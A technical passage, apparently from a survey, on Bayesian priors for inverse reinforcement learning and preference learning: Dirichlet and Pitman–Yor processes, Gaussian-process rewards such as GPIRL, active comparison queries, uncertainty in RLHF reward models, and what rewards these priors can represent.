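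Changing the customers from people to steps changes what the prior assumes. In Choi and Kim's model, a large cluster represents a common kind of person, and it is reasonable to think that the next person probably belongs to it. In Michini and How's model, a large cluster represents a subgoal that took many steps to reach. If one subgoal has 40 steps and another has 2, the prior favours the first by 20 to 1 for the next ambiguous step, although a nearby subgoal may matter just as much to the demonstrator as a distant one. The restaurant rule also ignores the order of the steps, so the model can find the places a person wanted to visit, but the order of the visits has to come from the recording.

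### Pitman–Yor priors in IRL

IRL systems with a Pitman–Yor prior are rare, if any exist. The closest work is on rankings. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) puts a Pitman–Yor prior on the ways of dividing a collection of ranked lists into groups, and gives each group its own preference weights. The lists correspond to trajectories, though there is no environment to plan in. Hisakado, Sano and Mori (2017), in *The Pitman-Yor process and an empirical study of choice behavior*, use a version of the restaurant rule to model how people on the Japanese bulletin board 2ch.net choose a thread to post in, given the most recent posts. The rule describes the behaviour directly, with no underlying reward function.

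The rarity of Pitman–Yor priors has little to do with computation. Converting Choi and Kim's sampler only requires replacing nₖ with nₖ − d and α with α + dK in the cluster proposals. The reward updates can stay the same. The same substitutions apply to the predictive prior's weights. With nine trajectories in three clusters and α = 1, the probability that the next driver has a new reward is 10% under the Dirichlet process and 17.5% under a Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.25.

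*Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2024) recommends the Pitman–Yor process for data such as natural language, where a few words are very common and new rare ones keep appearing. Human values might follow the same pattern, with a few widespread outlooks and many unusual ones. Experiments with three simulated drivers or four video game players are far too small to test this.

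## Gaussian processes as priors over one reward function

Choi and Kim's model learns how rewards differ between people, but each person's reward is still a weighted sum of features. A weighted sum of greenery and noise cannot express the preference of a walker who enjoys trees only where it is quiet. A Gaussian process prior does not require a weighted sum, so the reward can be a nonlinear function of the features where the data support it.

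### Mean function and kernel

A mean function and a kernel define a Gaussian process. The mean function m(x) gives the expected reward of a place with features x before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards of two places. For any finite list of places, the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution with those means and covariances. Most work on rewards sets m to zero everywhere, so almost all of the prior's assumptions come from the kernel.

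The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel with one weight per feature:

k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

Here v is the prior variance of the reward at any single place, and λⱼ sets how quickly rewards can change as feature j changes. The length scale of that feature is 1/√λⱼ. If λⱼ is zero, the kernel ignores feature j completely. (This kernel also makes every draw very smooth, which limits the rewards it can represent.)

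Suppose the rewards u at n places are known. Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between those places, and let k* be the list of covariances between them and a new place x*. With a mean function of zero, the reward at x* has a normal distribution with

mean = k*ᵀK⁻¹u and variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*.

For example, suppose greenery and noise are each scored from 0 to 1. The park scores 0.9 for greenery and 0.1 for noise, the street scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a quiet back lane scores 0.5 and 0.1. The park has a reward of 1 and the street has a reward of 0. With v = 1, the lane's predicted reward depends on the feature weights as follows.

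| Weight on greenery | Weight on noise | Predicted reward of the lane | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If only noise matters, the lane is equivalent to the park, so its reward is certain. The park and the street differ in both features, so walks along those two routes reveal little about which row is right. A learner that fits the weights to data needs places where the features vary separately.

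### GPIRL

In IRL, the learner observes actions but not rewards. The GPIRL algorithm, introduced in Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), therefore treats the rewards at a chosen set of points as unknowns and fits them jointly with the kernel's parameters.

GPIRL uses the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, which is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational model. The probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a′). This Q assumes that the person keeps choosing noisily after the current step, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's Q assumes that they choose perfectly from then on. The model has no β, so the scale of the rewards has to account for how reliable the person is.

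Maximising this likelihood with a separate reward for every state would fit the behaviour, but the result would have no structure to carry over to a new environment. GPIRL therefore maximises a sum of three terms:

log P(D | r) + log P(u | θ) + log P(θ), with r = KᵣᵤK⁻¹u.

The vector u holds the rewards at the chosen places, called inducing points, and θ holds v and the feature weights. Kᵣᵤ holds the covariances between all states and the inducing points, so the formula for r is the prediction formula above applied to every state at once. The first term measures how well the rewards explain the behaviour. The second equals −½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½log|K| plus a constant. Its first part penalises rewards that vary in ways that are unlikely under the kernel, and its second part penalises kernels that allow a lot of variation. A gradient-based optimiser adjusts u and θ together. It can get stuck in local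 optima, so Levine and colleagues restart it from several random points.

Inducing points keep the computation manageable, because each iteration inverts K and the time this takes grows with the cube of K's size. In a world of 1,024 states, inverting K with 100 inducing points takes about a thousandth of the time it would take with every state. Levine and colleagues use the feature values of all the states in the demonstrations and add random ones up to a set number. In principle, two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that the choice of inducing points also affects whether the solution can cover the true reward.

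Learning u creates a problem that ordinary regression does not have. If every feature weight shrinks to zero, the kernel treats all places as identical and −½log|K| grows without limit. In regression, such a kernel is ruled out because it would fit the observed outputs badly. In GPIRL, as Levine and colleagues explain, the outputs can shrink to zero as well, so the objective becomes infinite at a reward function that is zero everywhere, which trivially explains all behaviour. To prevent this, GPIRL assumes a little noise in the positions of the inducing points and adds the term −½tr(K⁻²), which penalises kernels that make one point's reward an exact function of another's.

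The last term of log P(θ) favours rewards that depend on few features. It subtracts Σ log(λⱼ + 1), a penalty that rises steeply near zero and more slowly as the weights grow. For a total weight of 10, the penalty is 2.4 if the weight is all on one feature and 6.9 if it is spread evenly over ten. Levine and colleagues chose this form because it gave the best results. It corresponds to a density proportional to 1/(λⱼ + 1), whose integral is infinite, so it can help find a single best estimate but is not a proper prior for averaging over possible values.

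### The warped kernel

The kernel above gives rewards the same expected rate of change everywhere, but many rewards are flat over wide regions and then jump. For example, a driver who slows down near police cars may care a great deal whether the nearest one is one or three car-lengths away, but not whether it is three or ten.

Levine and colleagues handle this by passing each feature through a sigmoid before measuring distances:

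w(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − c)/b)).

With the centre c at two car-lengths and b = 0.25, distances of 1, 3 and 10 become 0.02, 0.98 and 1.00, so the first two are far apart and the last two almost coincide. GPIRL learns c and b for every feature jointly with the rest of the model. The warp assumes that each feature has one region where detail matters, so it would poorly fit a driver with a second threshold at ten car-lengths. It also makes the search harder, because if b becomes small before c reaches the right place, the gradient for c vanishes and the optimiser stops there.

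### The uncertainty that GPIRL discards

Given the rewards at the inducing points, a Gaussian process still leaves the other rewards uncertain. Levine and colleagues call the distribution over these other rewards the training conditional. Accounting fully for the uncertainty would require averaging the likelihood of the behaviour over this distribution, but that integral has no closed form. GPIRL instead sets the variance to zero and uses the mean as the reward for every state.

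If every state is an inducing point, ignoring the variance changes nothing in the training environment, where the variance is zero, but it does matter in new environments. In the first row of the table, the lane's reward is 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the walker would prefer the lane to the park. GPIRL would keep only the 0.71, and an assistant using it would always choose the park. GPIRL also keeps only the single best u and θ, although ten mornings of walks leave the rewards of the park and the street uncertain too.

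In practice, GPIRL produces a single reward function, the mean of a Gaussian posterior over rewards. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) nevertheless cites this mean to contrast GPIRL with methods that learn a single reward function. The Gaussian process acts as a penalty on complicated rewards, but the algorithm never uses its variance, which could be used to warn users about unfamiliar states. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the variance to learn a cautious policy that avoids states with uncertain rewards, or to show the expert where more demonstrations would help.

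### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in two simulated settings. Like Choi and Kim, they measured how much value the learner loses under the true reward. They repeated each test in eight random environments and also applied each learned reward to four new environments without further demonstrations. This is a stronger test than Choi and Kim's, which used the same road for learning and evaluation.

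Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. About one move in three goes in a random direction. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. The features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. Demonstrations are paths of eight steps. From 16 paths, or 128 steps in a world of 1,024 states, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 paths, it continued to do so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, although only 2 of the 24 distances affected the reward at 12 colours.

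The highway has three lanes, with cars and motorcycles that belong either to civilians or to the police. The agent can drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The target behaviour is to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic whenever the police are within two car-lengths. Levine and colleagues used 2 to 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each and, in a separate test, 2 to 16 demonstrations by a person. When the features were distances sorted into bins, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new ones. The earlier methods found rewards that worked on the training roads without identifying the right features. GPIRL did about as well with the human demonstrations as with the synthetic ones, which suggests that the maximum-entropy model described human errors on this task reasonably well.

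The main competitors were maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward, the same method with a Laplace prior favouring few features, and FIRL, an earlier method by the same researchers that builds combinations of features but assumes an optimal expert. Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and would expect linear maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well if given good features. In objectworld, with the distances already sorted into yes-or-no features, just one more feature, for being close to both colours at once, would make the reward linear.

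The experiments show that GPIRL can find a simple interaction between features without being given it, and can ignore many irrelevant features. They did not test whether a Gaussian process is better than other nonlinear functions, because no competing method combined a different nonlinear reward with the same model of behaviour. The synthetic demonstrations also came from the model that GPIRL assumes. The new environments rearranged familiar objects, so they did not test predictions for feature values far from those in the demonstrations.

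### Learning the features with a deep Gaussian process

A squared-exponential kernel encodes the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tested a case where this assumption is false. In their "binary world", every cell of a grid is red or blue, and the features of a cell are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

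Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore turn the best reward into the worst. Two blocks can also have the same reward despite differing in eight of the nine features, if each has four blue cells, all in different positions from the other's. Adjusting the feature weights cannot help, because all nine cells matter equally. The useful feature is the number of blue cells, which is not in the list.

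A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another. Jin and colleagues' model maps the original features to a few hidden ones in the first layer, adds a little noise, and maps the result to rewards in the second. The maximum-entropy model then links rewards to actions as before. Cells that are far apart in the original features can end up close together in the hidden ones. After training, plots of the hidden features show cells with the same reward in clear clusters, although these cells were thoroughly mixed in the original features.

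Both GPIRL and the deep version did well in the binary world where they were trained, but the deep version did much better in new ones. It also beat GPIRL in objectworld and matched the intended behaviour more closely on the highway. These gains come from a more flexible prior rather than better use of uncertainty. Jin and colleagues set the variance of the reward layer to zero, as GPIRL does. They also use single best values for the hidden features when predicting rewards in a new environment, because the full calculation takes too long. The user still chooses a kernel for each layer and the number of hidden features, but what those choices assume about a person's values is harder to see than with one kernel on greenery and noise.

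### Learning from comparisons

People sometimes find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to demonstrate what they want. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the model that most later work on such comparisons uses. Each option x has a hidden value f(x), and f has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. When a person compares x and y, independent normal errors with variance σ² affect both values, and the person picks the option that then looks better. The difference between the errors has variance 2σ², so

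P(x preferred to y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y))/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The curve is close in shape to the logistic one of the Boltzmann-rational model.

The posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, but Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with one. They use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable values of f and fits a normal distribution that matches the posterior's curvature there. Finding these values is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local optima. The prediction for a new pair is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/s), where μₓ and μᵧ are the estimated values and s² is 2σ² plus the posterior variance of the difference f(x) − f(y). Unlike GPIRL, this method keeps the variance. If σ = 0.5 and the lane's reward is 0.71 ± 0.67 as before, the walker prefers the lane to the park with probability 0.38. Ignoring the variance would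 give 0.34. Greater uncertainty about an option's reward moves the prediction closer to one half.

On five standard data sets, the method made fewer errors than a support vector machine, and the difference was statistically significant on three. Giving each feature its own weight cut the error rate on Boston house prices from 12.9% to 10.4% but raised it slightly on the other four data sets. The largest rise, from 14.4% to 16.6%, was on a data set with 27 features and only 100 comparisons, too few to show which features matter. The preferences in these tests came from sorting known numbers such as house prices, so the tests do not show how well the model fits human choices.

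The 2005 model assumes that a single hidden value ranks all the options. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) question this assumption in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The 2005 model's best fit to one such cycle is that the three options are equally good and each choice was a coin flip. Chau and colleagues generalise the model so that it can represent the cycle. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers further variants, including models of people who can't tell similar options apart and people with several conflicting utilities.

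Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, apply the comparison model to IRL. They treat each observed action as preferred to the ones the person did not take, and compare Q-values where Chu and Ghahramani compare f. Each action's reward has its own independent Gaussian process, so under this prior the reward for turning left at a corner carries no information about the reward for turning right. For small problems with a Gaussian prior and an optimal expert, they show that finding the most probable reward is a convex problem. The solution is the reward closest to the prior mean that makes the observed policy optimal. A prior mean of zero is then a poor choice, because it pulls the solution towards a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

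### Choosing what to ask

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it pays to choose the questions carefully. Chu and Ghahramani suggested picking the pair with the highest expected information gain but left this to future work. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, did it for robots. Their robot shows a person two trajectories, asks which is better, and learns a reward f over a few features of a trajectory, such as its speed. It chooses the pair that maximises

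H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average is over the current posterior for f. The first term favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict. The second favours questions that the person would find easy if the robot knew f. Showing the same trajectory twice scores zero, because the answer would be pure noise.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves all comparisons unchanged, so Bıyık and colleagues fix f at zero for one arbitrary trajectory x₀. They subtract k(x, x₀)k(x₀, x′) from a kernel with variance 1, which is the same as conditioning the prior on f(x₀) = 0. The model can still represent the same preferences, because any reward function can be shifted to be zero at x₀. But the constraint changes the prior probabilities of those preferences, so it does introduce an assumption, although they say it does not. The difference in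 reward between x₀ and a very different trajectory has a prior variance of 1, while the difference between two trajectories that are far from x₀ and from each other has a variance of 2. The prior therefore expects weaker preferences in comparisons that involve x₀. Enough answers will correct this, but the choice of x₀ has some influence when there are only 15.

In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods and 5 random test questions. They then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

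| Reward model and questions | Test accuracy | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The gap between the first two rows is the benefit of choosing the questions. The gap between the first and last rows arises because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme of the range, so it cannot favour a target in the middle. The ratings are stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, which rest on 50 test answers in total, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.62 is only six answers. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

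Current research still uses the 2005 likelihood. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derive an exact formula for how one answer changes the expected value of every option. Suppose σ is scaled so that the probability is Φ(f(x) − f(y)), and the walker first answers that they prefer the park to the street. Under the kernel from the table with both weights at 4, the park's expected reward rises from 0 to 0.44 and the street's falls to −0.44. The lane's rises to 0.25, although the question didn't mention it. The kernel alone determines how much an answer about two places changes the expected rewards of the others.

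Wu and Gardner use the formula to choose the pair whose answer should most increase the expected value of the best available option. With slightly noisy answers, this method beat all the alternatives on five of six test functions, which had 2 to 7 inputs. Their goal differs from that of Bıyık and colleagues, who wanted to learn the reward everywhere. Questions chosen to find a person's favourite option tend to reveal little about their views on bad options, which could matter if a machine later has to choose between bad options.

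### Why neural networks took over in high dimensions

Bıyık and colleagues note that their method still needs a small set of hand-designed features. Text is much harder to handle, because no short list of features describes a chatbot's answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on human preferences, therefore uses a neural network as the reward model. The network learns its own features from pairs of answers and the human choice between them. Ordinary training produces a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

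In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) compared the two approaches on a standard test function with a narrow curved valley, using simulated comparisons and a ten-hour limit. With two inputs, the Gaussian process completed about 850 comparisons in that time, and the neural method ended with 44% less error. With ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the neural method completed all 4,000. With 50 inputs, the Gaussian process was not feasible.

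Cercola and colleagues attribute the failure at 650 comparisons to the computation needed to invert K, which grows cubically with the size of the matrix, but this explains only part of it. 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 options, and a covariance matrix of that size takes up about 14 megabytes, while the machine had 13 gigabytes of memory. The implementation must be responsible for much of the failure, and inducing points, of which Wu and Gardner use at most 200, would reduce the computation further. The more fundamental problem, which Cercola and colleagues also mention, is the amount of data needed. With a squared-exponential kernel, an observation is informative only about points within a length scale or so. Covering each feature with three values takes 9 points for two features, 59,049 for ten and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty. Long length scales or many irrelevant features can reduce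 these numbers, but only if the prior or the data identify them.

To recover some uncertainty, Cercola and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of the network, which has about 512 parameters in a language model. The reward is then w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's learned features and w has a normal distribution with covariance Σ. This is again a Gaussian process, with kernel φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x′), but it has a fixed number of parameters and treats the learned features as certain. If the network has failed to learn a feature that people care about, the variance will not reflect this.

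They used this uncertainty to choose comparisons for a small language model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model judged the comparisons in place of humans. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences, against 56.1% for ordinary RLHF and 50% for guessing. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9% for the two methods, from a single run. These results suggest that choosing better comparisons helps, but they do not show that the uncertainty is accurate.

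In IRL, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines a neural network with a Gaussian process more closely. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a list of learned features. A squared-exponential kernel on the embeddings determines how the Q-values vary together. Rewards then follow in one step from

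R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)].

The reverse calculation, from rewards to Q-values, requires solving a planning problem, which made earlier Bayesian methods slow. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so the method approximates it with a normal distribution. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance between the implied distribution of rewards and the prior. The method learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, whereas earlier Bayesian IRL methods that kept the full uncertainty could handle only finite problems or a few continuous dimensions.

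In an ordinary Gaussian process, the prediction formula makes the variance return to its prior value far from the data. Here the network outputs the standard deviation, and training compares the rewards with the prior only at the states it uses, so nothing forces the standard deviation back to its prior value at states unlike those. The paper therefore recommends also training on states the expert never visited, where a measure of uncertainty is most useful.

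## Which rewards the prior can represent

Bayes' theorem multiplies prior probability by likelihood, so a set of reward functions with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever behaviour is observed. Dirichlet and Gaussian process priors can exclude reward functions in this way even when statisticians describe their support as "full" or "large". Those terms are relative to choices the researcher has already made, above all which features describe a situation and what counts as a state.

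### Support, typical draws and prior mass

An object is in the support of a prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that object. For a single reward value, a uniform prior on [−1, 1] has that interval as its support, and a normal prior has the whole real line. For reward functions, the support also depends on how the distance between functions is measured, because two functions can be close on average but far apart at one point.

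An object can belong to a prior's support even if the prior never produces it. For example, a prior that gives positive probability to every fraction, and to nothing else, never produces √2, but √2 is in its support because every interval around it contains a fraction. Similarly, every draw G from a Dirichlet process is discrete, yet smooth distributions can belong to the support.

A learner may not find the truth even if the prior's support contains it. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), counterexamples by David Freedman and others convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unreliable in nonparametric problems. Schwartz showed in 1965 that the posterior settles on the true distribution P₀ if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions P with KL(P₀‖P) < ε. Here KL(P₀‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,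 the average of log(p₀/p) over data from P₀.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) shows how a prior with full support can fail without this condition. Suppose an observer could read everyone's reward gap between park and street directly, and no two people had exactly the same gap. The observer puts a Dirichlet process prior on G and a further prior on α. Under a Dirichlet process, a lack of ties is evidence that α is large, and a large α pulls the estimate of G towards G₀. If the prior on α is exponential with mean 1, the estimate converges to a mixture of 68% the true G and 32% G₀ as the number of people grows. With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavier tail, it converges to G₀ whatever the true G is. With a half-normal prior, it converges to the true G. The support is the same in all three cases.

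Inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem because the observer sees noisy behaviour rather than rewards. If two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their Q-values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the log-probability of any choice under the Boltzmann-rational model differs by at most 2βε/(1 − γ). Reward functions near the truth therefore predict nearly the right behaviour. If the true reward is in the prior's support under this worst-case distance, Schwartz's condition holds for repeated independent trajectories. The posterior then concentrates on reward functions that predict the right behaviour, though not necessarily on the true reward within the feasible set.

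### What a Dirichlet process can reach

*Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* (Hjort, 2000) gives a short proof of which populations the Dirichlet process can represent. Let Q be any target distribution of rewards across the town, and divide the possible reward functions into finitely many groups A₁, …, Aₖ. A draw G is near Q if it gives each group nearly the same share as Q does. The shares under G follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG₀(Aⱼ). When these are all positive, every combination of shares has positive density, so G lands near Q with positive probability. If G₀ gives a group probability zero, so does every draw.

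Under weak convergence, the usual notion of closeness for distributions, the result is

support of DP(α, G₀) = {Q : the support of Q lies inside the support of G₀}.

The concentration parameter does not appear. The same holds for the Pitman–Yor process, whose stick-breaking fractions can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (Hjort also considers a stricter notion of closeness that compares the share of every set. Under a normal G₀, a town where everyone's gap is exactly 1 is in the weak support but not in the strict one, because G₀ gives the single value 1 probability zero.)

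"Full support" thus means that the prior can represent any mixture of the reward functions that G₀ can generate. In Choi and Kim's model, G₀ generates weights on features the researcher chooses. Their normal G₀ allows any weights, and their uniform G₀ allows only weights within its bounds. With either one, the prior cannot represent a town resident who likes trees only where it is quiet, unless the researcher includes that combination as a feature.

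The support also doesn't determine how much probability the prior gives a population. Suppose G₀ is standard normal for the park–street gap. The prior probability of a town where at least 99% of people have a gap between 0.9 and 1.1 is about 0.06% when α = 1 and about 10⁻²⁰ when α = 10. The second prior allows near-consensus in theory, but the posterior would favor it only after an enormous amount of data.

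### What a Gaussian process can reach

For a Gaussian process, the support depends on a set of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors*, build it from finite weighted sums of the kernel,

f(x) = Σ cᵢk(xᵢ, x), with squared norm ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and then add the limits of all sequences that converge in this norm. GPIRL's reward r = KᵣᵤK⁻¹u is one of these sums, with squared norm uᵀK⁻¹u. Its main penalty on u is half the squared norm, so GPIRL always returns a member of the RKHS for whatever kernel it has learned.

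Karvonen (2026) notes in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* that a draw from the process belongs to its RKHS with probability zero when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional. A draw equals Σ Zᵢhᵢ, where the functions hᵢ form an orthonormal basis of the RKHS and the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Its squared norm would therefore be Σ Zᵢ², which is infinite when the basis is infinite. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains a more general result, Driscoll's zero–one law, under which a given RKHS, including a larger one, contains a draw with probability either zero or one.

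The support is the closure of the RKHS, meaning the RKHS plus every function that its members can approximate as closely as desired. Van der Vaart and van Zanten's proof starts by showing that the process stays within ε of zero with positive probability. Shifting the centre from zero to a function h in the RKHS reduces that probability by a limited factor:

P(‖W − h‖ < ε) ≥ exp(−½‖h‖²) × P(‖W‖ < ε).

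Here W is a draw from the prior, ‖W‖ without a square is its largest absolute value, and ‖h‖² is still the squared RKHS norm. The prior therefore gives positive probability to every neighborhood of h, and to every neighborhood of any function that functions in the RKHS can approximate arbitrarily well. These functions make up the closure of the RKHS, and a draw from the prior lies in that closure with probability one.

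Ghosal and Roy, in *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression*, report that for many kernels, including the squared-exponential, the prior's support under the worst-case distance contains every continuous function on a bounded region. A continuous reward function can be arbitrarily irregular and still be in the support. A reward function with a jump is not, because continuous functions cannot converge to it uniformly, but it is in the support if distance is measured by the average difference over the region. On a grid with finitely many distinct states, the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible list of rewards.

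However, *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) shows that every function in the squared-exponential kernel's RKHS is real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. Draws from the process are analytic too. If such a function is constant in any small region, it is constant everywhere. The prior will therefore never produce the reward function of a driver who cares about police cars only when they are within two car lengths.

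Such a reward can still be in the support, but the prior may put very little probability near it. The difference between the rewards at two places is normal with variance 2v(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between those rewards under the kernel. With v = 1, a difference of at least one unit has the following prior probability.

| Distance between the places, in length scales | Probability of a difference of 1 or more |
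|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | about 10⁻²³ |

A reward that is also flat on both sides of the jump is even less likely under the prior. A shorter length scale, inferred from the data, can overcome this, but it makes the reward less predictable everywhere, including where it is flat. GPIRL's warped kernel shortens the length scale only around one threshold per feature. For ordinary regression, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011) prove in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* that the error shrinks to zero for every continuous function, at a speed that depends on how well the prior's smoothness matches that of the true function.

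### Rewards that add up to one

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use a Dirichlet prior differently. They treat one person's reward function as a probability distribution over states, so the rewards are nonnegative and sum to one. A draw from their prior is therefore a single reward function, not a population of them. A separate parameter c, with a gamma prior, plays the role of β.

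This restriction mostly just rescales the rewards, so the prior can usually still represent a walker who dislikes something. Suppose the walker's rewards for home, park, street and office are 0, 0, −1 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives 1, 1, 0 and 1, and dividing by the total gives ⅓, ⅓, 0 and ⅓. The walker's dislike of the traffic is now represented as a liking for everywhere except the street. If c is tripled to offset the division, the walker chooses exactly as before. Adding 1 to each reward doesn't affect the choice because both routes take the same time.

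Adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour when people can choose when to stop, but with γ < 1, adjusting the final rewards can prevent this. Adding b to the reward of every state before the end and b/(1 − γ) to that of each final state raises every path's discounted total by b/(1 − γ). The normalisation therefore excludes no behaviour when γ < 1, provided that final states have their own rewards. When γ = 1, it excludes some behaviour. If no reward is negative, an extra minute outdoors can never reduce the total, so the model cannot represent a walker who simply wants to get the journey over with.

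Because of the normalisation, each state's average reward under the prior is one divided by the number of states if every Dirichlet parameter equals 1. Adding 96 streets that the walker never visits to the four-state map therefore lowers the park's average reward from 0.25 to 0.01. Choices under the prior then become much more random unless the researcher also rescales the prior on c. And because c covers both how strongly people care and how reliably they choose, the model can't be used to tell whether one person cares more than another. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf present the separation of c from the rewards as an advantage, which it is for computation.

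### Four hard cases

A finite reward function cannot represent an absolute prohibition when actions carry risk, because no finite penalty rules out every small chance of breaking it. Suppose the walker refuses to cross a flowerbed whatever the gain, all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The total discounted reward from everything else is then at most 10, so a penalty above 10 rules out any action that is certain to cross. But with a penalty of 10, a 1% chance of crossing is worth taking for any gain above 0.1. Ruling out every 1% risk requires a penalty above 1,000, and smaller risks require larger penalties.

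Priors treat even the modest version very differently. A penalty above 10 has probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under a standard normal prior, 2 × 10⁻⁵ under a Laplace prior of unit scale, and zero under a flat prior on [−1, 1]. Evidence for a large penalty also accumulates slowly. Suppose β is 1 and the penalty is the only difference between crossing and walking round. Under the normal prior, the most probable penalty is 5.2 after a thousand refusals to cross and 11.4 after a million. An assistant that relied on the second estimate would cross the flowerbed for a gain of 12. A Gaussian process also spreads the penalty to similar places. Learning that the flowerbed has a reward of −10 lowers the expected reward of a place one length scale away to −6.1, even if the walker doesn't mind crossing that place.

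No reward function can represent a lexical priority between two continuously varying quantities, such as putting safety first and considering convenience only between equally safe options. Each level of safety would need its own interval of reward values, with no overlap. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational numbers.

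The priority is much easier to represent when safety has finitely many levels. If safety moves in steps of 0.1 and convenience ranges from 0 to 1, a weighted sum works for single choices without risk when the weight on safety is more than ten times the weight on convenience. Two independent standard normal weights are both positive and meet this condition 1.6% of the time. A linear model can therefore learn such a priority quite easily, but risk brings back the original problem because expected safety can take any value between the levels.

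A linear model and a Gaussian process both give the park the same reward on any two mornings with the same recorded features, so neither can represent a preference that depends on an unrecorded feature. Suppose there are dogs in the park on half of all mornings, and the observer doesn't record them. The walker values the park 2 units more than the street when there are no dogs and 2 units less when there are, and so takes the park half the time overall. After 1,000 mornings, the inferred difference in reward between the park and the street is about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The observer is confident that the walker is indifferent, even though the walker had a preference every morning.

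A reward function on states cannot represent a goal that depends on history if the state leaves out that history. For example, a person who wants coffee delivered to an office values arriving there with coffee but not without it, and a state that records only the location cannot distinguish the two. Such rewards are called non-Markovian. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) represents them with a reward machine, which has a finite number of memory states. Each observation updates the memory state and produces a reward. Combining the memory state with the location gives an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the Boltzmann-rational model works as usual.

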